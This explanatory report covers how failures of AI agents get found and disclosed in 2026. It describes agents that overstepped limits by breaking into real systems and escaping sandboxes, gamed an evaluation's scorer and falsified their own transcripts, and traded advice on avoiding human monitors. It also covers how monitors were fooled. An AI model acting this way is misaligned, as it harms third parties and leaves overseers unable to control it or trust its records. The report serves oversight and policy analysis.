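In almost half of all cases, the organisation did not detect the intrusion itself. Ransomware victims most often learned of the intrusion from the attacker, which Mandiant attributes to criminals' need to announce themselves to collect a ransom. The figures do not show how often an outage was the first sign. Some of the 41% may have noticed that their files would not open before they saw a ransom note, while others may have caught the intruder earlier.

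Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that maintains attackers' access, averaged 393 days. Mandiant finds that the intruders who stay longest often use legitimate credentials and built-in tools, so their activity blends in with normal administration. This supports the premise about credentials, at least for human attackers. The report adds that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion they can no longer see how it began.

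It is hard to say whether agents would go undetected for more or less time than intruders do. An agent that oversteps may explain its actions in its transcript, while an intruder tries to hide. But defenders have spent decades learning to recognise intruders, and an agent is supposed to be inside the system. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, so its figures are little evidence about agents either way.

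Investigators can calculate how long an intruder went unnoticed only after someone finds the intrusion. The typical figure of 14 days therefore leaves out every intrusion that nobody has found, and is probably too low for intrusions as a whole.

### Why known incidents cannot give the total

Any list of known agent failures will overrepresent outages if people find them more often than silent failures. Imagine 100 failures in a year. Ten cause outages, and people find 90% of those, or nine. The other 90 are silent, and people find 10% of those, also nine. The public record then contains 18 failures, half of which involved outages, although only a tenth of all failures did.

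In general, the ratio of outages to silent failures in the record equals the true ratio multiplied by how much more likely people are to find an outage. Here the true ratio is one to nine, and people are nine times as likely to find an outage, so the recorded ratio is one to one. Someone who has only the record cannot work backwards, because very different worlds produce the same 18 cases:

| Share of silent failures found | Silent failures | All failures | Outages as a share of all failures |
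|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| 1% | 900 | 910 | 1.1% |

Each row is based on ten outages, nine of them found, and nine known silent failures. The total number of failures could be 20 or 910, and counting the known cases more carefully would not show which.

Repairs can also reduce outages much more than silent failures. Suppose each of the 100 failures has its own cause, and engineers permanently fix the 18 they know about. Of the 82 causes left, 81 produce silent failures. The company would have far fewer outages the next year and could honestly report the improvement, but it would still have 90% of its original silent failures.

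To estimate the total number of silent failures, the shop would need to know what share of them it finds. It could plant some, for example by having the assistant send made-up customers' addresses to a test account, and count how many its staff notice. If they noticed two out of 20, the best estimate of that share would be 10%. With so few trials, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so if the shop knows of nine silent failures, the total could be from about 30 to more than 700. The planted failures would also have to be about as hard to notice as the real ones.

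### What "often" can mean

Security monitoring does catch silent failures. Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment and attacked a third party* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and monitoring tools at OpenAI raised two alerts in June and July 2026 that did not depend on an outage. AISI noticed its agents' attacks because of unusual network traffic. In Mandiant's investigations, the share of organisations that detected an intrusion themselves rose from 43% to 52% in a year. But monitoring also misses a good deal. Willison (2026) reports that outside researchers later uncovered an attack that OpenAI's agents made in May on RubyGems, another public software index.

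Outages feature in many published cases of agent failure, including PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, and in that sense people often discover failures through them. But published cases probably overstate the share of failures that involve outages, because a lost database makes a better story than a misdirected email. No census of agent failures exists, and there is no evidence that most of them come to light through outages or cause one.

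The evidence better supports the claim that, other things being equal, people are more likely to notice a failure that stops a service than one that doesn't. The size of the difference depends on what else the operator monitors. PyPI had researchers scanning for malware, and the difference between its two cases was 26 minutes. If the shop has only an uptime check, the difference could be months, and the shop could infer almost nothing from a year without an outage about whether its assistant had been sending out customers' addresses.

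## Breach disclosure and the search of old records

If the shop wanted to know whether its assistant had been sending out customers' addresses, it could search its stored logs and emails. It would need a reason to start and some idea of what to look for, and another company's account of its own failure can provide both. In 2026, such searches uncovered break-ins that the victims had never noticed. The agents responsible were ones that AI developers were training or evaluating internally, not agents in customer products.

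### Four kinds of disclosure

A company that says it has "disclosed" a failure may have told any of four audiences, and each can look for different things.

| Kind of disclosure | Who receives it | What it helps them find |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability report | The maker of the flawed software | The flaw, and similar ones in the same code |
| Notice to an affected party | The organisation whose system or data was involved | What happened on its own systems |
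| Report to a regulator | A government authority | A pattern across several companies |
| Publication | Anyone | The same kind of failure in their own records, or in public ones |

On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw that had given its agents administrator access to Artifactory. Vulnerability reports like this are usually private, so that the maker can fix the software before attackers learn about the flaw. JFrog eventually credited OpenAI's models with finding nine previously unknown flaws and patched them all, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*. Other companies that run Artifactory benefited from the patches.

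But a report about a flaw doesn't have to describe the incident that revealed it, and this one gave Hugging Face no warning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first named Artifactory publicly on 28 July, 22 days after telling JFrog and more than two weeks after the intrusion.

A notice to an affected party is only useful if it is specific. If the shop's assistant had tried to log in to a supplier's stock system, the supplier would need to know when, from which address and by what method. With those details, its engineers could find the attempt in their logs in minutes. A regulator, unlike either company, can compare the shop's report with those of twenty other shops that rent the same model. Publication reaches people the company would never have thought to contact, but it can help attackers if it comes before the repair.

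### The search at Anthropic

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic says this disclosure prompted it to start searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all cyber evaluations. By the end of the second day, they had identified six runs in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

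The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network, and were told they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, had left the machines connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, where 15 systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

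The earliest of these incidents happened in April, at least 85 days before the review found it. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not detected anything. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned about the upload from its own review.

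Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. That fairly describes how the models got online, but it explains less about what they did next. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system but continued the attack.

Meta reported a case on 5 August, six days after Anthropic's post. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during tests in May, at least three months earlier. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to acknowledge such a case in 2026. The dates alone cannot show whether earlier announcements led Meta or Google to look for cases of their own. Either company could have known about its case from the start and decided to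 publish once others had. Anthropic, however, explained why it started looking.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 18 June 2026, and the government first heard about it 12 weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

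OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent ran internally, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed, then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public search interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

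The dates below are in Australian time, which is why the access falls on 19 June.

| Days after access | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 54 | 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the case by this date |
| 83 | 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 84 | 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
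| 88 | 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists |
| 97 | 24 September | News of the breach becomes public in Australia |
| 109 | 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

The accounts agree that OpenAI found the case in August but differ on how long it then waited. The tabled documents show that it knew at least 29 days before it sent the email. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which draws on BBC reporting, puts the gap at more than a month. Both could be right, because OpenAI learned of the breach by 12 August at the latest and may have seen the first sign of it earlier that month. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

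The way OpenAI sent the notice caused further delay. OpenAI was reporting a breach to an affected party, but it wrote to an inbox for public tips about security flaws and described a "security vulnerability". Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and treated the message like any other tip. Senior officials, including the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator, heard nothing for nine days. OpenAI's chief executive had met the deputy prime minister about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, so the company had a much more direct way to reach the government.

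At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to share partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports that he agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. The government had not detected it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

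Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, found related activity without any help from OpenAI. It studied the public records of urlquery.net, a service that visits a web address on a user's behalf and reports what it finds. Agents had used the service's browser to get around restrictions on their own access. IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI en la mira tras brecha en Gobierno de Australia* summarises three cases from May and June:

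- At the University of New Mexico's digital library, agents made seven attempts to find a weakness while trying to retrieve a photograph.
- At Data USA, a public data platform, they tested for several kinds of vulnerability after their badly formed queries returned errors.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they looked for exploitable flaws after getting errors. A protective service blocked those requests, but the agents retrieved a public file from a server used for testing.

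None of these tasks involved security. The agents were looking for information and started attacking when they could not get it, much as the agent at the Medicare portal did. Transluce found no evidence that any of the attempts succeeded, but it warned that the public records were incomplete and that agents might have used private scans or other methods. Its report covered the health institute, the site the agent had tried before the Medicare portal, but not the break-in at the portal. Finding the break-in required OpenAI's transcripts or the portal's logs.

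### How a look-back review works

A look-back review is a search of stored logs and transcripts for failures that nobody noticed at the time. Suppose the shop reads that another retailer's assistant leaked customers' addresses. It first decides which records could show the same failure, such as every reply its assistant has sent since launch. It then writes a program to check them, for instance by flagging any reply that contains an address other than the recipient's. Staff read the flagged replies and check them against the order database, because some customers send gifts to a friend's house. For each real leak, they find out whose address it was and tell that person.

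The program matters because reading a sample would rarely be enough. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs contained a break-in. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance.

OpenAI's search was far larger, covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By October the company was using AI models to go through about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Even one false alarm in every 10,000 runs would leave staff with 100,000 false alarms to check per billion runs.

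The search can only cover records that still exist. If Services Australia kept its logs for the 90 days that Mandiant found common, it would have lost its record of the break-in on 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email. With the same 90-day limit, an organisation that Anthropic's models attacked in early April would have lost its record before the notice arrived on 27 July. The developer may still have the agent's transcript, but the victim could not check it against its own logs or find out whether somebody else had used the same weakness.

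Reviewers also have to define a failure before they can search for it, and they usually base the definition on the last incident. Anthropic looked for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off, because that was how OpenAI's agents had escaped. Such a search would miss an agent that stayed inside its environment and read files it was not authorized to read. The monitor that OpenAI adjusted after the Hugging Face incident has the same limit. A review of old records that finds nothing is therefore no stronger evidence than any other clean result.

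Reviewers can also find a failure and misclassify it. In May and June 2026, agents used DseWiki, a largely abandoned German wiki for programmers, to trade answers and advice on avoiding human monitors. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. OpenAI did not disclose this activity until outside researchers published a report on it in September.

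According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company then explained that it had treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others. It had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that a model had acted in ways its developer did not intend. The distinction affected disclosure, because OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion within a day of discovering it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for misalignment.

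The two categories overlap. The agent at the Medicare portal was misaligned in OpenAI's sense, and it also broke into a server. If the shop filed a leaked address under "poor answers", the team responsible for answers might improve the assistant's instructions without telling the customer about the leak. A safer rule would be to ask whether the incident affected anyone outside the company, whatever its cause.

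### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents already exist, but most of them reserve their reporting duties for much greater harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of critical incident:

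- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
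- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in the Medicare case or in Anthropic's three cases, so only the last definition could apply, and it probably does not. The Medicare agent got around the Australian government's restrictions, not OpenAI's monitoring, and Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open. The Hugging Face intrusion fits the definition better because those agents forged credentials and evaded OpenAI's network controls, but lawyers could argue over whether that amounted to deception and whether it showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

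New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Reading some program files on a statistics server would be hard to fit under any of these. Data-breach laws would not have required a report either, because they generally cover personal information, and the portal held none.

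Even if the Medicare case had qualified, these deadlines would have shortened only part of the delay. Counted from 12 August, New York's deadline would have expired on 15 August and California's on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But both periods begin when the developer learns of the incident, so neither would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. The report would also have gone to a US state authority, which would have had to pass it on to the Australian government.

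Australia plans a broader reporting duty. In November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time. The duty would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, so a company could not avoid reporting by classifying one as the other. The government had not yet set the deadline for reports and expected to introduce the legislation in 2027. Știrile ProTV reports that the review also proposed a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

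### The incentive to stay silent

A company that finds an old break-in nobody else has noticed has a financial reason not to disclose it. After its email, OpenAI faced a government taskforce, questions in parliament and calls for prosecution, although HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no current Australian law. By Kwon's account, the breach might have remained unknown if OpenAI had stayed silent. Companies that search thoroughly also find more incidents to disclose, so a developer that has reported none may be the safest, or it may not have searched its records.

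Suppose disclosure would cost the shop $1 million in lost business, and there is a 5% chance that an outsider would otherwise discover the failure. If the shop cared only about money, it would disclose only if being caught would cost it more than $20 million. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, that threshold would fall to $2 million. Lawmakers can therefore encourage disclosure by raising the penalty for concealment, making disclosure cheaper, or making discovery more likely. Australia's plan makes disclosure cheaper by giving companies that report on time some protection from penalties. That protection would have to be limited, or a company could neglect its security and avoid penalties by reporting each failure promptly.

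Outside researchers make discovery more likely, as the wiki case shows. The Nightingale Collective, the group that found the agents' messages, had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems, as TNW points out. Its members rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The evidence linking the accounts to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names that suggested a connection, and much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI uses. OpenAI acknowledged the case the day after the report appeared.

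Publication then helped others search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the group's data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Within a few hours he was sharing sites the report had not mentioned. By 10 September, six independent investigations had found more than ten sites, according to The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026). The activity on these sites did not amount to hacking, but OpenAI had not disclosed it.

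These researchers read public pages, which carries little legal risk in most countries. To confirm that the Medicare portal was vulnerable, someone would have had to send it a command, which could have been a crime. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and it has no force in Australia. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers at their own company, but not outsiders.

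There is reason to limit such protection. CodeWall's agent gained the ability to change McKinsey's whole production database before anyone at McKinsey knew it was there, and a less careful researcher with that access could do real damage. A law could unconditionally protect people who search public records, but protect those who test live systems only if they stop once they have confirmed a flaw, copy only the data they need as proof, and promptly tell the owner. A researcher who found that the shop's assistant would reveal a stranger's address could then report it after one test with their own address, without fear of a lawsuit. Without that protection, they might reasonably say nothing, and the shop might not learn of the flaw until a customer complained.

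## Third-party review: access, independence and scope

The researchers who traced OpenAI's agents across public websites did not need anyone's permission, so OpenAI could not limit what they looked for or published. But they could not read any of the agents' transcripts. A company that invites outside reviewers can show them much more, though it then has a say in the terms of the review.

Suppose the shop hires a security firm to examine its refund assistant and then advertises the assistant as "independently reviewed". That claim would be true even if the firm saw only the mailbox, skipped the case memory at the shop's request, and reported its findings only to the shop. To judge the review, a customer would need to know what the firm could see, who chose what it examined, who decided what to publish, and who checked the fixes.

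The answers vary from one contract to another, but these arrangements are typical:

| Form of review | What reviewers may see | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication | Who checks the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by a government institute | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Either, depending on the agreement | The developer, and sometimes the institute in later tests |
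| Outside red-teaming | The product, sometimes its code and credentials | The client | The client | The testers, if the client pays for a retest |
| Compliance certificate | Policies, records and staff | The organisation, within the standard's rules | The certificate is public, the findings usually are not | The auditor, at the next visit |
| Audit | Policies, records and staff | The client, or a law | The client, unless a law requires publication | The auditor, at the next audit |
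| Incident investigation | Transcripts, logs and staff | The company, unless an authority can compel it | The company and the investigators, by agreement | Often nobody outside the company |

### Government institutes

Government testing of the leading American models began with voluntary agreements. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*.

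CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent came out of this relationship. OpenAI had given the team early access, so the testers understood the product's architecture before they attacked the released version. They found two flaws, which OpenAI patched within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which summarises the company's announcement. This made customers safer, but OpenAI described the flaws publicly only about two months after the tests, and the evidence that the patch worked also comes from OpenAI.

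The UK's AISI had a longer engagement with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of models, some with protections removed, and the two met every week. AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to TMCnet. Regular contact lets testers attack a safeguard again after the developer repairs it, which a single test before launch doesn't allow. A government institute can also publish findings that embarrass a developer, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks.

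Independent testers still face the same technical limits as a company's own testers. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

### Hired testers, certificates and audits

Outside red-teaming can correct some of the biases of a developer's own staff. Kennedy and colleagues list three common complaints about in-house exercises: the testers know too much about the product, use the developer's own categories of harm, and are too alike. The organisers of an exercise at a security conference in October 2024 chose testers from the 30 best scorers in their earlier public competition. The testers attacked office software that used generative AI, looking for six kinds of harm from a published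 list.

The companies behind those products had applied to take part, and the organisers accepted four of them. Companies that volunteer are probably more confident in their products than those that don't, so the results can't represent the whole market. A company that hires testers privately has even more control, because it can choose what they test and keep the findings to itself.

A certificate usually concerns an organisation's procedures. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls and check that they operate. An auditor examines whether it does so, but the organisation decides which offices, systems and services the certificate covers. The shop's model supplier could hold a valid certificate that covers its billing department but not the servers that run the model.

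Even a certificate with the right scope is weak evidence about a particular attack. The people who attacked LiteLLM needed only a stolen publishing credential and a few hours. A supplier in the same position could have passed an honest audit a month earlier and stayed certified throughout the attack. The certificate would have been good evidence that the supplier had a procedure for revoking stolen credentials, but not that none had been stolen since the audit. The shop would learn more from the auditor's full findings, including the systems covered and the exceptions, than from the certificate on the supplier's website.

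The shop could commission a narrower audit that doesn't end in a certificate. For example, an auditor could take 200 refunds above $200 and check that a named employee approved each one. This would test whether the approval rule worked in practice. To find out whether the assistant had split large refunds, the auditor would also need to look for several small payments to the same customer.

### What METR and Redwood could see

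Outsiders had unusually deep access in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and the investigation's report details the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They studied agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, using records that nearly all dated from 7 to 13 July.

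OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more, and received about 200. During a second visit, they tested whether these were enough by taking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could initially trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

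OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the message board's name. This time Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and another six to a likely source. They concluded that they had transcripts from well over 95% of the agents' activity on the board, excluding the parts lost to computer resets and early cut-offs. A sample of 100 is too small to establish the figure that precisely, but the collection was clearly far more complete than the first one.

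In this larger collection, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. In the whole collection, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

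### What the agents wanted

OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on the same day and explained the attack differently. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

An agent in ExploitGym submits a "flag", a piece of data hidden inside a program, to prove that it has broken into that program. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood Research, the agents had worked out how the evaluation generated its flags and could produce the right one for any problem. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to also examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the cheat would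 have worked. The agents went to Hugging Face to look for records of other runs that might show how the scorer made its decisions.

The investigators' account better explains why agents kept attacking when they already had the answers. It doesn't rule out OpenAI's, because some agents did look for solutions to particular problems, and OpenAI may have been describing why agents first became interested in the site. The two explanations suggest different fixes. Hiding the solutions more carefully would have done little to discourage agents that already had the flags. Removing impossible problems would have helped more, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the intended route.

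### Records that the agents had altered

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to falsify them. Some broke out of their sandbox and replaced part of the software that carries out tool calls. The transcript would then record one command while the computer ran another.

Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the collection. All were small, obvious tests. In one, an agent entered a command that should have printed "REAL" and paused, but the reply "SPOOFTEST" came back immediately. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed at least one case the team already knew about. A successful large falsification might leave no sign. The investigators thought it unlikely that one had occurred, because they would have expected to see intermediate attempts as well, and they found none.

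They did not learn until the third visit that the agents had succeeded in falsifying entries. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, its report would have overstated the transcripts' reliability. An investigator at the shop could guard against this by comparing the refund assistant's transcript with the payment service's own log, as long as the assistant could not change both.

Another weakness of the analysis was that the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did so because many transcripts ran to several million tokens (words or parts of words). Even at one million each, a person reading eight hours every working day would need about 30 years to finish 1,300 of them. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

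Sol made mistakes that a careful human reader would probably have avoided, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but they were not confident they would have detected one. Sol's unreliability weakens their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans. It affects their count of messages less, because they could check the count by simpler methods.

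A model from another developer might have been less biased in favor of OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential records to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem, though it would have been somewhat less capable.

### Who set the limits

OpenAI defined the period under investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. The investigators write that OpenAI set the start at 26 June, although they reviewed almost nothing from before 7 July. Both versions of the period exclude the May messages and the 19 July attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

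The two sides also agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they were told to do, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether ExploitGym's design had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so their work cannot confirm the report's claim that new monitoring would have caught the agents earlier.

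METR and Redwood also could not run the internal model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it from its own researchers too. They could read what the agents wrote, but they could not run replays like the ones Anthropic ran with Mythos 5 to test what would have changed the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and help identify improvements. CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that may give experts access to sensitive material but gives the public no independent account of what they found. Outside reviews of safeguards can also leave repairs unverified. METR and Redwood reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026 after a separate pilot review, but had not verified the repairs OpenAI said it had made, according to The Straits Times' *External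 evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report on Hugging Face. It let the investigators publish only 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private version contained more than 100, and it withheld details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can't check this, but it would have been awkward for OpenAI if the investigators had refused to say it.

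Even with these limits, the public learned things from the review that were not in OpenAI's report. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for including almost none of the models' reasoning, which the investigators quoted repeatedly.

Critics objected that the team was too small, the period too short and the list of questions too narrow. Some also said the inquiry was not independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite anyone next time. They wanted something closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a government agency that investigates air crashes and can demand evidence.

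The investigators' own account partly supports this objection. Reviewers who need a company's permission to return have a reason to be cautious in their criticism even if they are unpaid. The investigators took no fee, but they were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they write that this affected judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions.

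Before this inquiry began, METR argued that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner than a full one, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The report on Hugging Face appeared 37 days after OpenAI discovered its part in the attack, and it corrected the simplest explanation of why the attack happened. This is a good reason to begin with a narrow inquiry but not to stop there, because the questions left out included whether the same thing could happen again.

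### Forty-four incidents and the search for causes

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, had already documented 44 smaller incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some agents escaped their sandboxes or gained permissions they should not have had. Others invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

For METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. The incidents in the report came from public documents, private reports by the companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. Nobody knows how many runs these incidents were drawn from, so their total is not a failure rate.

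This access let METR reach a broader judgement than testing one released model would support. It concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR took this as evidence that current models would find such an attack very hard.

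On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR called for independent researchers to lead or thoroughly review investigations of the most serious incidents. It wanted them to establish what an agent did, what "motives" lay behind it and how training produced them. The Decoder lists the access this would require:

- Investigators would run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.
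- They would read complete transcripts and interview staff.
- They would search the training data for earlier cases.
- For the deepest investigations, they would remove part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changed. Researchers call this an ablation test.

At OpenAI, the team got the transcripts and the interviews. An ablation test could have shown whether the unauthorised messages in the internal model's training had caused its later behaviour, or whether a model trained without them would have built a message board anyway. But the test would have been expensive and would have required OpenAI to reveal far more about how it trains models.

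### Embedded evaluators

Investigators invited in after a failure have to reconstruct events from whatever records remain. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a voluntary pledge to place outside evaluators inside the company permanently, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR.

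Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

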